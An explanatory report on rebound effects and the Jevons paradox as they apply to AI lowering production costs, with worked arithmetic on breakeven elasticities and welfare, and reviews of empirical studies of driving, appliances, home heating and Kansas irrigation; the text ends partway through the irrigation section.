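# Rebound effects when AI makes production cheaper, and whether efficiency raises total harm

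## What rebound and backfire are

Economists call the extra use of a resource that follows an efficiency gain the rebound effect. When the extra use is so large that total consumption ends up higher than it would have been without the gain, they call it backfire, or the Jevons paradox, after the English economist William Stanley Jevons. His 1865 book *The Coal Question* described how this had happened with coal in Britain. Engines that burned less coal for the same work had made steam power cheaper, factories and mines had found more uses for it, and the country's total consumption of coal had grown. Jevons therefore rejected the common expectation that better steam engines and furnaces would make Britain's cheap coal last longer, calling it "wholly a confusion of ideas". Artificial intelligence (AI) now raises the same question of whether efficiency increases total consumption, because it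 is becoming cheaper to run and lowers the cost of producing many other things.

Jevons used blast furnaces to explain the mechanism. An industry's coal use equals the number of works multiplied by the average tonnage each one burns. If furnaces need less coal per ton of iron, profits rise, new capital enters the trade, the price of pig iron falls and customers buy more of it. Eventually, the additional furnaces burn more coal than the improved ones save. Where this did not happen within one industry, Jevons expected its growth to stimulate others that also burned coal.

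Much of Jevons's evidence came from the steam engine. In 1769 an average engine could raise 5.59 million pounds of water by one foot on a bushel of coal, and Jevons put the best engine of 1859 at 80 million. In the second edition, a year later, he warned that a change of measure had muddled the later figures, and claimed only an "at least ten-fold" improvement. Thomas Savery's early engine was so wasteful that hardly anyone could afford to run it, and so, Jevons wrote, "it consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high". Scottish ironmakers had cut their coal use per ton of iron to less than a third while their total coal use rose tenfold, which implies that they were making over thirty times as much iron.

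These before-and-after comparisons cannot show how much coal Britain would have burned with the old engines, because its population and trade were growing anyway. Jevons also limited his claim to industry. Households burned about a third of the coal, and he thought most of any coal they saved would stay in the ground for later generations.

### Measuring rebound

Rebound is the share of the expected saving that fails to appear because use expands. Suppose a factory uses 1,000 units of electricity a year and installs motors that should save 100. If consumption falls by only 70, to 930, rebound is 30%. If consumption instead rises by 10, to 1,010, the factory has lost the whole expected saving and 10 units more, so rebound is 110% and the motors have backfired. In general:

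rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)

Rebound is a percentage of the expected saving, so a rebound of 30% in this factory is only 3% of its electricity. The actual saving is measured against what the factory would have used with its old motors, which may differ from what it used last year. If orders pick up for an unrelated reason and the factory adds a night shift, the extra electricity it uses is not rebound.

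Efficient products tend to differ from the old ones in other ways. Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2015), in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, give the example of an efficient air conditioner that is also smaller and fits different windows. They separate the response to efficiency alone from the response to all the changes together, and warn that many estimates mix the two. The same problem is likely with AI, because if a new model is both cheaper and more capable, part of any jump in use after its release is a response to the capability.

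### Direct, indirect and economy-wide rebound

A driver who buys a fuel-efficient car pays less per mile, so they may drive more. This extra use of the service that became cheaper is called direct rebound.

Indirect rebound comes from spending the saved money on something else. The UK Energy Research Centre's *An assessment of the evidence for economy-wide energy savings* gives the example of a family that insulates its loft and puts the savings towards an overseas holiday. The size of the effect depends on the purchase, since a flight uses far more fuel per pound spent than a book does. Saved time can also cause indirect rebound. *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford, 2025), which applies these categories to AI, points out that people may spend the hours a household robot frees on shopping or travel.

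Economy-wide rebound is the total rebound, including effects through prices, investment and growth. If enough drivers switch to efficient cars, demand for oil drops and its price falls, so drivers elsewhere who still own old cars buy more fuel. Cheaper energy services can also draw investment into energy-intensive industries, and a technique from one industry can spread to others. Gillingham and colleagues show that the price channel cannot produce backfire by itself. Oil gets cheaper only because total demand has fallen, and if consumption returned to its original level, the price would too. Claims of backfire therefore depend on the growth channel, which is the hardest to measure.

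Authors define these categories differently. Sorrell (2007), in *The Rebound Effect*, counts the effect of lower energy prices as indirect rebound, but the term more commonly refers only to the spending of saved money.

### The Khazzoom–Brookes postulate

Khazzoom (1980) revived the question in *Economic Implications of Mandated Efficiency in Standards for Household Appliances*, objecting that forecasters derived energy savings "mechanically" by assuming that a 1% gain in an appliance's efficiency would cut its energy demand by 1%, as if nobody would use it more. Brookes (1990), in *Energy Efficiency and The Greenhouse Effect*, argued more broadly that more efficient energy use goes together with higher total consumption. Two years later, in *The Khazzoom-Brookes postulate and neoclassical growth*, Harry Saunders named after them the formal claim that if real energy prices stay fixed, efficiency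 gains raise energy consumption above what it would be without them.

Saunders showed that standard growth theory allows this result under certain conditions, but wrote that the analysis was "by no means proving" the postulate. According to *The Energy Rebound Battle* in *Issues in Science and Technology*, the result depended largely on how easily firms can substitute energy for labour, capital and materials. Other energy economists, including Michael Grubb and Amory Lovins, argued that economy-wide rebound was small and that efficiency policy would cut energy demand substantially.

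Sorrell and Dimitropoulos (2007), in *UKERC Review of Evidence for the Rebound Effect*, found flaws in both the theoretical and the empirical case for the postulate but thought it deserved more attention than it had received. They considered backfire more plausible for general-purpose technologies such as steam engines and electric motors, particularly when producers adopt them at an early stage, and less plausible for technologies such as thermal insulation. AI looks much more like a steam engine than like insulation, which is a reason to take the possibility of backfire seriously, but we can't estimate the size of the effect from this comparison.

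### Three meanings of "AI makes production cheaper"

The phrase can mean that AI itself gets cheaper to run. For example, Google reported that the energy used by a median text prompt to its Gemini apps fell 33-fold in a year. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) cites this figure in a warning about rebound. This case is the closest parallel to Jevons's engines, because each unit of output takes less of a resource and we can compare the expected saving with the actual one.

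The phrase can also mean that AI lowers the cost of making other goods. Here the parallel is looser, because the saving is often in labour. Suppose AI halves the cost of designing and marketing a jacket. Each jacket still takes as much fabric and dye as before, so any extra jackets sold because of the lower price increase total resource use. A rebound percentage can't be calculated for the fabric, because no saving of fabric was expected. Saunders had already noted that efficiency gains in labour and capital can increase energy use. Sometimes AI also saves materials or fuel, for instance by planning shorter delivery routes, and that saving has to be weighed against the resources used by additional sales. In farming, AI could raise or lower total resource use. One agricultural specialist in *Expert Assessment* (2025) could imagine AI "supercharging" the Jevons paradox there.

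Finally, AI can lower the cost of acts that are harmful in themselves, such as writing fraudulent messages or breaking into computers. Fossil fuel extraction raises a similar problem, since burning the fuel does the damage. Luccioni and colleagues point to the AI tools that oil and gas companies use in exploration and drilling to increase their yield. In these cases, the resources used in production matter less than the harm that follows. Halving the electricity used per fraudulent message does not help the victims, and if the lower cost leads to more successful frauds, total harm goes up.

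One improvement can have all of these effects at once, since a cheaper language model cuts costs for both a clothing company and a fraudster. But evidence about one effect does not apply to the others, so a finding that data centres use less electricity would not show whether fraud had risen or fallen.

### Units, money and resources

Jevons was counting tons of coal, but in current debates about AI, "Jevons paradox" often refers to something else. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing tokens (the word fragments in which AI companies measure and bill the use of language models), considers the objection that such a tax would blunt the Jevons paradox. The imagined critic wants to protect wider use of AI and the welfare that comes with it. This objection concerns how much AI is used and has no bearing on whether resource consumption rises. Jevons was a little loose about this too. One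 of his analogies was about money (lower tolls can bring in more revenue), and another was about labour (the sewing machine had increased the demand for seamstresses).

The three quantities can move quite differently. The numbers below are invented.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens used | 1 billion | 10 billion |
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $1 |
| **Money spent** | **$10,000** | **$10,000** |
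| Electricity per million tokens | 1 kWh | 0.5 kWh |
| **Electricity consumed** | **1,000 kWh** | **5,000 kWh** |

The customer's bill has not changed, use has grown tenfold and electricity consumption has grown fivefold. The price fell faster than the electricity per token because electricity is only one of the costs behind it. Cheaper chips or thinner profit margins can also lower the price. If electricity per million tokens had instead dropped to 0.05 kWh, total electricity consumption would have halved despite the same tenfold growth in use. So you can't tell whether resource use has risen from a rising token count or a flat bill, though people regularly argue as if you could.

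The choice of unit also matters. If a model uses half as much electricity per token but ten times as many tokens per task, it uses five times as much electricity per task. Sorrell and Dimitropoulos advise measuring efficiency narrowly, for a device or process, and consumption as broadly as possible, because a narrow count of consumption misses any that has moved elsewhere. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) gives the example of a firm that used to check a tenth of its transactions and might check all of them, ten times as many, once machines can do it cheaply. The effect on the firm's total resource use would depend on what each check consumes and what the machines replace. According to the paper, the Jevons analogy "should not be converted into a law".

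Resource use is only a stand-in for harm. Emissions usually rise and fall with energy consumption, but Gillingham and colleagues note that this doesn't hold when the fuel changes, for instance from coal to natural gas.

### Price elasticity of demand

How far use expands depends on how strongly buyers respond to price. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by 1%. (They often write it with a minus sign, because price and quantity move in opposite directions, but this report leaves the sign out.) At an elasticity of 0.5, a 10% price cut increases sales by roughly 5%, and buyers spend less in total. At 1, total spending stays about the same, as in the table. Above 1, total spending rises, as it did with Jevons's tolls.

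In simple cases, the elasticity gives the direct rebound. Suppose the use of an air conditioner has an elasticity of 0.5 with respect to its running cost. A 1% gain in efficiency makes each hour of cooling 1% cheaper, so the owner runs the machine 0.5% more, and half of the expected saving disappears. The forecasts that Khazzoom criticised were implicitly based on an elasticity of zero.

Researchers seldom observe how people respond to efficiency itself. Sorrell explained in the Breakthrough Institute's *Understanding Energy Efficiency Rebound* that researchers studying car travel usually rely on fuel prices instead, because these have varied more than the efficiency of cars. They estimate how drivers respond to the cost of a mile and assume that the response is the same whether cheaper fuel or a more efficient engine lowered that cost. This assumption may be wrong, because drivers see the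 price of fuel every time they fill up and may pay less attention to their car's efficiency.

The shortcut also works only if the resource makes up most of the running cost and the saving reaches the buyer. Many goods that AI makes cheaper fail one or both conditions. Labour may account for most of the saving, and the seller may keep part of it as profit. The elasticity still indicates how many more units people will buy at a given price, but whether total harm rises also depends on pass-through (the share of the cost reduction that reaches buyers) and the harm per unit.

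An elasticity estimated over one range of prices may be a poor guide to demand in another. Demand can respond weakly to several price cuts and then jump when the next one makes a new use profitable. When Jevons wrote, the steam plough was barely competitive with horses, and he was certain it would become common on farms once a better engine cut the cost of fuel. Estimates from small price changes can easily miss such a jump, which matters for AI because its price has been falling by large multiples.

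## When cheaper production raises total harm: the arithmetic

The total harm from a product equals the number of units people buy times the harm each unit causes. A new production method may reduce the harm per unit, but if it also lowers the price, people will buy more. In the simplest case, the change in total harm depends on three numbers: the share by which harm per unit falls (a), the share by which cost per unit falls (c) and the price elasticity of demand (e).

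### The breakeven elasticity

Suppose sellers pass the whole cost reduction on to buyers, so that a price of 1 becomes 1 − c. Each 1% fall in price raises sales by about e%, and over a large price cut these small increases compound. Sales therefore grow by a factor of (1 − c)^(−e). If the price halves and the elasticity is 1, for example, sales double. Each unit now causes only 1 − a times as much harm as before, so:

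total harm after ÷ total harm before = (1 − a)(1 − c)^(−e)

Total harm has risen if this ratio is above 1. Setting it equal to 1 and taking logarithms gives the elasticity at which the extra sales exactly cancel the improvement:

breakeven elasticity = ln(1 − a) ÷ ln(1 − c)

If demand is more elastic than this, total harm goes up.

*AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) writes the same condition in terms of output. In its model, energy use rises once output has grown by more than a ÷ (1 − a), where a is the fraction of energy saved per unit. If each unit takes 20% less energy, a 25% increase in output cancels the saving.

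### Saving energy

Suppose energy makes up 25% of the cost of a glass bottle, and a better furnace cuts the energy per bottle by 20%. The cost of a bottle then falls by 20% of 25%, which is 5%. The breakeven elasticity is ln(0.8) ÷ ln(0.95), or about 4.35, so a 5% price cut would have to increase sales by 25% for the industry to use as much energy as before. The elasticities for driving and household electricity that Gillingham and colleagues consider most reliable are much lower, mostly between 0.05 and 0.4.

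With an elasticity of 1, the industry's energy use would fall by 16% instead of 20%, a rebound of about 21%.

Backfire requires a high elasticity here because energy is only a quarter of the cost. For small improvements, the breakeven elasticity is roughly 1 divided by energy's share of the cost, so it would be about 10 if energy were a tenth. If energy were the whole cost, harm and cost per unit would fall by the same share and the breakeven elasticity would be 1. In a 2006 working paper, John Dimitropoulos and Sorrell derived this simpler rule, in which backfire requires an elasticity above 1, and explained why it can mislead. A driver also has to pay for the car and its maintenance and spend time at the wheel, and cheaper fuel reduces none of these.

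They also pointed out that efficient equipment often costs more to buy. If the better furnace added 3% to the cost of a bottle, the net cost reduction would be only 2%, and the breakeven elasticity would rise to about 11.

### Saving labour

Suppose that AI saves labour in design and marketing, as in the earlier jacket example, and lowers the cost of a T-shirt by 30%. Each shirt still takes the same materials and shipping fuel, so a is zero. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the breakeven elasticity is also zero, and any increase in sales raises total harm. With an elasticity of 0.5, sales and harm both rise by about 20%.

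The table compares these two cases with a mixed one, in which AI also reduces the harm per T-shirt by 5%.

| Price elasticity of demand | Change in total harm: energy-saving (a = 20%, c = 5%) | Labour-saving (a = 0, c = 30%) | Mixed (a = 5%, c = 30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20% | 0% | −5% |
| 0.5 | −18% | +20% | +14% |
| 1 | −16% | +43% | +36% |
| 2 | −11% | +104% | +94% |
| 5 | +3% | +495% | +465% |

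The breakeven elasticity in the mixed case is only 0.14, so a small environmental improvement that comes with a large labour saving is unlikely to prevent total harm from rising.

Much of the cost reduction from AI probably resembles the last two columns more than the first. Language models mostly take over or speed up desk work, such as writing, programming and answering customers, which saves employers wages. The energy saving is usually smaller than the time saving. According to He and colleagues, finishing a task sooner does not reduce a building's heating and lighting unless the employer also cuts office space or opening hours. The first column may be a better guide for exceptions such as AI systems that control the cooling of buildings.

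Harm per unit can also rise, because the AI system uses electricity and cheaper design may lead companies to make more elaborate products. If energy per T-shirt went up by 2%, a would be −2% and total energy use would increase even if nobody bought an extra T-shirt. UKERC, the UK Energy Research Centre, reviewed the evidence and concluded that much past technical change had increased the energy intensity of production.

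A rebound percentage can't be calculated when no saving was expected, and it is of little use when the expected saving is small. In the earlier example, a 30% price cut with an elasticity of 0.5 raises sales by 20%, whatever the energy saving per T-shirt. Rebound is 78% if each T-shirt takes 20% less energy, 371% if it takes 5% less, and 1,933% if it takes 1% less. The percentage grows only because the expected saving shrinks. *How Large is the Economy-Wide Rebound Effect?* (Stern, 2020) avoids the problem by reviewing only technology that saves energy. For labour-saving AI, it makes more sense to report the change in total harm directly.

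### What the formula omits

The formula assumes that producers pass their entire cost saving on to buyers. If the glassmakers pass on only half of theirs, the price of a bottle falls by 2.5% and the breakeven elasticity doubles to about 8.8. If the T-shirt makers passed on half, the breakeven elasticity would stay at zero, but at an elasticity of 1 sales would grow by 18% instead of 43%. Owners may also spend or invest the retained profit in ways that cause harm elsewhere.

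Extra sales may also displace other sales. A company that cuts its prices can double its sales by taking customers from competitors, while total T-shirt sales hardly change. The formula therefore needs the elasticity of the whole market, which is usually much lower than that of one company. Even then, the extra T-shirts might replace other clothes. Suppose people buy 20 more T-shirts and therefore 10 fewer sweatshirts, each of which causes three times as much harm as a T-shirt. The harm from T-shirts rises by 20 units, but the harm from sweatshirts falls by 30. Goods that people use together can instead add to the harm, since someone who drives more may also eat out more. Chan and Gillingham (2015) showed in *The Microeconomic Theory of the Rebound Effect and Its Welfare Implications* that these relationships bias the usual formulas for turning an elasticity into a rebound estimate.

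Demand can become saturated. Dimitropoulos and Sorrell expect the rebound from efficient heating to drop quickly once a home is warmer than about 22°C, and to be larger in poor households, which are further from having all the heat they want. Time also limits demand, since even a free film takes two hours to watch. Saturation makes a big difference when prices fall steeply. If a price falls by 90% and the elasticity stays at 1, sales grow tenfold. But if the elasticity is 1 for the first halving of the price and only 0.2 after that, sales less than triple. *Energetic and economic aspects of rebound, Part I* (Heun et al., 2025) develops a framework for large price falls and satiated demand, because the standard formulas apply only to small changes.

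Demand can be saturated in one respect but not in others. A fridge already runs all day, so a more efficient one won't run for longer, but its owner may choose a larger model or keep a second one in the garage. Dimitropoulos and Sorrell therefore split the response into the number of devices, their size and how much people use them. Most studies of cars miss part of this response because they measure the distance driven but not any shift to heavier vehicles.

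Other scarce inputs can limit expansion. If the industry needs more cotton, its price will probably rise. Suppose AI has cut the cost of a T-shirt from $10 to $7, of which $3 is cotton, and the extra demand then makes cotton 20% more expensive. The T-shirt now costs $7.60, and at an elasticity of 0.5 sales rise by 15% instead of 20%. Other buyers of cotton will also use less. In the extreme case, where the supply of an essential input cannot grow at all, cheaper labour adds nothing to total output and the owners of the input charge more for it.

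Buyers spend the money they save on other things, which is the indirect rebound described in the previous section. With an elasticity of 0.5, the 30% price cut reduces total spending on T-shirts by about 16%, and whatever people buy with the difference also causes some harm. With an elasticity above 1, people spend more on T-shirts and have less left for other things, so harm elsewhere may well fall.

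Time savings, another source of indirect rebound, may not last. *Time-saving innovations and their impact on energy use* (Binswanger, 2004) showed that households might keep buying time-saving devices without gaining free time, because they respond by doing more. *Time Rebound Effect in Households' Energy Use* (Mizobuchi and Yamagami, 2018) modelled the effect on household energy use.

Finally, the formula covers one product and assumes the rest of the economy stays the same size. Workers replaced by AI may find jobs producing something else, and companies may invest their higher profits in new capacity. *Expert Assessment* warns that AI could raise resource use through economic growth, regardless of how efficient AI is.

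Saunders's growth model suggests that this effect could be larger for labour than for energy. In Stern's worked example, energy is 10% of costs, labour is 60%, and firms can substitute fairly easily between energy and other inputs. The rebound from an energy efficiency gain is about 78% at first and 83% once firms have built up more capital, so a 1% gain would eventually cut energy use by about 0.17%. But on the same assumptions, a 1% gain in labour efficiency raises output, capital and energy use by 1% each, because the economy behaves as if it had 1% more workers. This result depends heavily on the assumption that the price of energy stays the same however much people use. Gillingham and colleagues are sceptical of such models, in which "nearly any outcome is possible" depending on how the modeller sets them up.

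### Income and substitution effects

A single elasticity combines two reactions to a lower price, which *A Microeconomic Framework for Evaluating Energy Efficiency Rebound and Some Implications* (Borenstein, 2014) separates. Suppose a household spends $2,000 a year on petrol, and a more efficient car would save it $500 for the same mileage. Through the income effect, the household is $500 richer and will spend the money on many things, including some extra driving. Through the substitution effect, the household will drive more and buy less of other things because driving is now cheaper relative to them. This second effect can lower energy use elsewhere, for instance if the family drives to the coast instead of flying.

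The distinction between income and substitution effects matters when the efficient product costs more. If the new car costs an extra $500 a year, the household is no richer, so there is no income effect. But each mile is still cheaper, so the substitution effect remains.

Borenstein also considers prices that differ from the cost of supplying one more unit. Electricity bills often include a charge per unit that pays for the grid. A household that saves electricity pays less of that charge, but the grid costs as much as before, so others have to make up the difference. The household's gain therefore overstates the gain to society, and so does any income effect calculated from it. The income effect is also larger when consumers have been making mistakes, because a family that had overlooked a cheap way to save energy gains more from adopting it than a family that had already compared the options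 carefully.

In illustrative calculations for cars and lighting, Borenstein found that rebound would reduce net savings by roughly 10% to 40%, and that backfire was unlikely.

Labour-saving AI raises a similar accounting problem, because the money that buyers save may be money that workers used to earn. If those workers remain unemployed, they will spend less, which offsets some of the income effect. The substitution effect remains, because T-shirts are still cheaper relative to other goods.

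### Costless and forced efficiency gains

According to Gillingham and colleagues, many estimates mix two kinds of change, which can also differ in cost. In what they call a zero-cost breakthrough, an innovation makes a product more efficient without raising its cost or changing its other features. In a policy-induced improvement, a government requires manufacturers to make the product more efficient, which may raise its price and change its other features.

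A mandated efficiency gain can save more energy than expected. The economists Fullerton and Ta modelled a stricter efficiency standard that makes appliances more expensive. This leaves households poorer, so they use less energy both through the appliances and through their other purchases. If the standard is costly enough, these cuts outweigh the extra use from lower running costs, and total rebound is negative.

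Their model also includes a case in which a costless innovation backfires. Suppose the law already requires efficient appliances and a manufacturer discovers a cheaper way to comply. The appliances become cheaper but no more efficient, so they save no energy directly, and people use more energy because they are better off. In the formula, a is zero and c is positive, as with the T-shirts.

Companies generally adopt AI because it saves them money, so its effects should resemble those of a costless breakthrough more than those of an expensive mandate. The comparison is imperfect because AI often also changes the product.

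For costless gains in energy efficiency, Gillingham and colleagues do not expect total rebound to exceed 60% in most cases. They call this a subjective assessment and add up three parts to reach it: 30% from consumers' own responses, 25% from lower energy prices and 5% from economic growth. The 25% reflects their view that the price effect in the oil market is about 20–30%. That effect could reach 76% if oil producers responded very little to price, but they think this unlikely in the long run. The growth estimate is the weakest. The two modelling studies they suggest for testing other values put it at 11% and 21%, and Gillingham and colleagues found hardly any evidence on whether an efficiency gain in one industry leads to innovation in others. The 60% figure also assumes an initial energy saving, so it can't serve as an estimate for AI that saves only labour.

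### When more harm is worth it

The same paper argues against treating rebound as a problem in itself. When driving gets cheaper, people drive more because they value the extra trips. Rebound therefore makes people worse off overall only if the external costs, meaning the damage to others that the buyer doesn't pay for, exceed the private benefits. An earlier version of the paper put this advice in a heading, "Don't Mitigate Rebound, Maximize Welfare". *Reconsidering the Rebound Effect*, a Common Resources blog post summarising the paper, called costless efficiency improvements "unequivocally welfare-enhancing", but added that costs such as air pollution from more driving have to be weighed against the benefits. The Breakthrough Institute's *E2e Scholars Acknowledge the Importance of Rebound* criticised other aspects of the paper but agreed that trying to suppress rebound was a bad idea.

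The argument is strong when efficiency gains lower total energy use. If rebound is 40%, consumers get more of what they want and pollution falls, so there is no trade-off. Labour-saving change involves a trade-off because consumers gain while total harm rises.

Suppose people buy 100 T-shirts at $10 each, the price drops to $7 because AI has saved $3 of labour per T-shirt, and sales rise to 120. Buyers save $3 on each of the first 100, which is $300. They valued the other 20 at somewhere between $7 and $10, say $8.50 on average, and paid $7, so they gain another $30. The total private gain is $330. Whether society gains depends on the external damage per T-shirt, which AI has not changed:

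| External damage per T-shirt | Increase in total damage | Net benefit of the 20 extra T-shirts | Net benefit of the whole change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $20 | +$10 | +$310 |
| $5 | $100 | −$70 | +$230 |
| $20 | $400 | −$370 | −$70 |

Total harm rises by 20% in every row. At $1 of damage per T-shirt, the extra T-shirts are worth more than the damage they do, so preventing their sale would make society poorer. At $5, society is still better off with AI than without it, because it saves so much on the T-shirts people were already buying. But the extra ones do more damage than they are worth, and society would gain another $70 by keeping the cheaper method and holding sales at 100. At $20, the damage from the extra sales is larger than all the private gains, so society is worse off with AI than without it.

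So rebound is harmful in this example once the damage exceeds $1.50 per T-shirt, whereas the cost reduction as a whole is harmful only above $16.50. That is more than the T-shirt's price, and few ordinary products are likely to do so much damage, but the $1.50 threshold is much easier to reach. People who agree that a technology is beneficial overall can therefore still have good reason to limit the extra consumption it causes.

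The calculation also counts the $300 saved on the first 100 T-shirts as a gain to society, which is correct only if the workers who used to earn it find equally valuable work elsewhere. If they remain idle and get no value from their free time, the $300 is a transfer from workers to buyers. The private gain is then only the $30 from the extra T-shirts, and $5 of damage per T-shirt is enough to make society $70 worse off.

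## Studies of drivers, households and farmers after efficiency gains

The T-shirt calculations assumed an elasticity. To find out how people respond in practice, economists have studied drivers, households and farmers after a service became cheaper or more efficient. These studies mostly measure direct rebound. American drivers have generally offset only a modest part of the fuel saving by driving more. But Mexican households used more electricity after getting new air conditioners, and Kansas farmers used more water after getting better sprinklers.

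### Cars

Comparing the owners of efficient and inefficient cars would exaggerate rebound, because people with long commutes have more reason to buy an efficient car and would drive further than average in any car. Small and Van Dender (2006), in *Fuel Efficiency and Motor Vehicle Travel*, dealt with this by estimating miles driven, the number of vehicles and their fuel efficiency together. They used annual data for the US states from 1966 to 2001 to see how driving in each state changed with fuel costs. They estimated a long-run rebound of 22%, compared with 34% from a simpler method that ignored the choice of car.

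The table shows their estimates, followed by those in *The Rebound Effect for Automobile Travel* (Hymel and Small, 2014), which applied the same method to data up to 2009.

| Period | Rebound within a year | Long-run rebound |
|---|---|---|
| 1966–2001 average | 4.5% | 22.2% |
| 1997–2001 | 2.2% | 10.7% |
| 1997–2001, if petrol had cost 58% more | 3.1% | 15.3% |
| 2000–2009 (Hymel and Small) | 2.8–4.2% | 17.8–25.5% |

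Rebound fell in the first data set mainly because incomes rose. A trip takes time as well as fuel, and time is worth more to people who earn more. If an hour's drive uses $5 of petrol, petrol is half the cost of the trip for someone who values the hour at $5, so a car that burns 10% less makes the trip 5% cheaper. For someone who values the hour at $20, the same car makes it only 2% cheaper. Petrol also became cheaper over the period, which further reduced its share of the cost.

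The size of the decline is less certain than its direction. When Small and Van Dender split their data into three twelve-year periods, long-run rebound was about 19% in each of the first two and 8% in the last. Their full model implied a steadier fall, from 32% to 24% to 10%. Hymel and Small confirmed that rebound declines with income, but they found that drivers became more sensitive to fuel costs from 2003, when petrol prices were climbing. Media attention and volatile prices explained about half of this shift. The last row of the table gives two ranges because the estimate depends on whether the model includes the shift.

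The long-run figures are also partly extrapolated. In Small and Van Dender's model, drivers make only about a fifth of their eventual adjustment in the first year, perhaps because some of it involves moving house. Small and Van Dender infer the rest from how slowly driving changes from year to year. Gillingham and colleagues think this requires strong assumptions and put more trust in estimates covering a year or two.

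All these estimates rely on the assumption that drivers respond to a more efficient engine as they would to cheaper petrol. When Small and Van Dender tested it, driving responded to the price of petrol but not to fuel efficiency. They kept the assumption because the model without it performed badly in other ways, and called it "justified although unproven". Greene also found no direct effect of fuel efficiency on driving, using national data for 1966–2007. But according to Gillingham and colleagues, a German study found no difference between the two responses, and Linn found a stronger response to efficiency than to fuel prices.

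Hymel and Small found that drivers cut their mileage after a price rise more than twice as strongly as they increased it after a price fall. An efficiency gain makes driving cheaper, so drivers probably respond to it as they would to a price fall. If so, studies that average the two responses overstate rebound.

#### Odometer readings

State mileage statistics are rough because some states counted passing vehicles only occasionally and others estimated mileage from fuel consumption. More recent studies use the odometer readings that garages record at vehicle inspections. Wenzel and Fujita (2018), in *Elasticity of Vehicle Miles of Travel to Changes in the Price of Gasoline*, analysed more than 30 million vehicles in four urban areas of Texas over six years. Annual mileage fell by 0.09% when the price of petrol rose by 1%, and by 0.16% when the fuel cost per mile rose by 1%. Drivers in poorer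 postal districts responded more strongly, as the income argument predicts.

A sample this large makes the estimate precise, but petrol prices changed across Texas at the same time, so there was no unaffected group of drivers to compare with the others. The records also track vehicles, not households. If a family drives its small car instead of its pickup when petrol is expensive, the pickup's mileage falls by more than the family's total mileage.

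In California, Gillingham (2011) matched vehicle registrations to odometer readings and estimated an elasticity of about 0.15 over roughly two years. A later study of his estimated 0.25. Hymel and Small point out that this higher figure depends on a jump in petrol prices between 2007 and 2009, when the United States also entered a deep recession and many people lost their homes. Gillingham controlled for unemployment and consumer confidence, but the recession may still have caused some of the fall in driving.

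#### Cash for Clunkers

In *Vehicle miles (not) traveled*, West, Hoekstra and colleagues (2017) used the US government's "Cash for Clunkers" programme rather than fuel prices. In the summer of 2009, the programme paid people to scrap an old car and buy a more efficient one. Only old cars rated at 18 miles per gallon or less qualified. Households just above and below this cutoff should be much alike, so a sudden difference in their later driving is likely to come from the programme.

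The sample was 126,147 Texas households that bought a new vehicle within eleven months of the programme's start. By the end of that period, households just below and just above the eligibility cutoff were equally likely to have bought one. The households that qualified chose cars that were 3.0–3.6% more efficient, but they did not drive more, and most estimates suggest they drove slightly less.

They had also bought smaller, lighter and less powerful cars, which cost about $1,600 to $2,200 less. West and colleagues believe that these cars were less pleasant to drive, and that this offset the incentive to drive more when each mile cost less. The result is therefore a good guide to policies that push people into smaller cars, but it does not show that efficiency alone has no effect, and it could hardly have done so with such a small gain in efficiency. With a rebound of 20%, a 3.3% gain would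 add only about 90 miles to the 13,750 that the average new car covered in a year, which is less than the statistical uncertainty in the estimates for new cars.

### Appliances and heating

Mexico's government began subsidising replacements for old refrigerators and air conditioners in 2009. The appliance being replaced had to be at least ten years old, and the retailer took it away to be destroyed. For *Cash for Coolers*, Davis, Fuchs and Gertler (2012) obtained electricity bills for almost every home in the country. They compared 957,080 participating households, before and after the replacement, with nearby non-participants, often next-door neighbours.

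Households that replaced a refrigerator cut their electricity use by 11 kilowatt-hours a month, or about 7%. Those that replaced an air conditioner increased theirs by 6 to 9 kilowatt-hours a month on average, and by about 16 in summer. Davis and colleagues put the saving from refrigerators at 8% in the version published in 2014, by which time the programme had reached 1.9 million households.

Participants volunteered, so they might have differed from their neighbours in ways that affected their electricity use. But among households that replaced refrigerators, consumption was almost flat in the months before delivery and dropped immediately afterwards, so something else is unlikely to have caused the fall. Comparing early participants with later ones gave similar results.

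The share of the disappointing result caused by rebound is harder to determine. The World Bank had predicted that a new refrigerator would save 481 kilowatt-hours a year, but the actual saving was 132. The formula from the first section would give a rebound of 73%. But refrigerators already run all day, so extra use can explain little of the shortfall. Davis and colleagues suggest that many of the old appliances had been working badly or not at all, and that the new ones were often larger or had extra features such as ice dispensers. The prediction was too high to begin with, and the 73% figure mostly reflects that error.

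Households can run air conditioners for longer, but here too rebound is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Davis and colleagues estimated that a new unit would have saved about 100 kilowatt-hours a year if people had used it for as long as the old one. Consumption instead rose by about 80 kilowatt-hours. For longer use alone to explain this, households would have had to run their air conditioners 26% longer after a 13% gain in efficiency, an elasticity of about 2. An older American study estimated an elasticity of 0.27. A higher figure is plausible for Mexican families, who were poorer and further from having all the cooling they wanted, but the electricity bills do not record hours of use. Consumption would also rise if a family replaced a broken air conditioner.

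A smaller field trial, published in 2008 and described by Gillingham and colleagues, came closer to isolating the response. American households received more efficient washing machines and increased their washing by putting more clothes into each load. The elasticity was only 0.06, and some of the increase may not have been rebound, since the new machines were also bigger and gentler on clothes.

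The results for home heating are less encouraging. Peñasco and Anadón tracked gas use in more than 55,000 homes in England and Wales between 2005 and 2017 (*Assessing the effectiveness of energy efficiency measures in the residential sector gas consumption through dynamic treatment effects*, 2023). Cavity wall insulation cut a household's gas use by about 7% in the first year, but the saving was negligible by the fourth. Loft insulation saved less, and its effect faded sooner.

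Some households may have kept their homes warmer because insulation had lowered their heating costs. Others may have built extensions, and the savings disappeared faster in homes with conservatories, which are hard to heat. An extension counts as rebound only if the family would not have built it without the insulation, and we can't tell that from gas records. Gas records also don't include indoor temperatures. A family whose cold house is now comfortable has benefited, even if its gas bill hasn't changed.

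### Irrigation in Kansas

Farmers in western Kansas pump groundwater through centre-pivot sprinklers, long pipes on wheels that sweep around a field in a circle. From the 1990s, many fitted nozzles that hang close to the crop, so that less water evaporates or blows away. State and federal programmes paid part of the cost, hoping to slow the aquifer's depletion.

Pfeiffer and Lin (2014), in *Does efficient irrigation technology lead to reduced groundwater extraction?*, used pumping records for individual wells from 1996 to 2005 to compare fields before and after farmers converted to more efficient irrigation equipment. They also compared converted fields with fields that still had the older equipment. On average, conversion increased the amount of groundwater farmers pumped.

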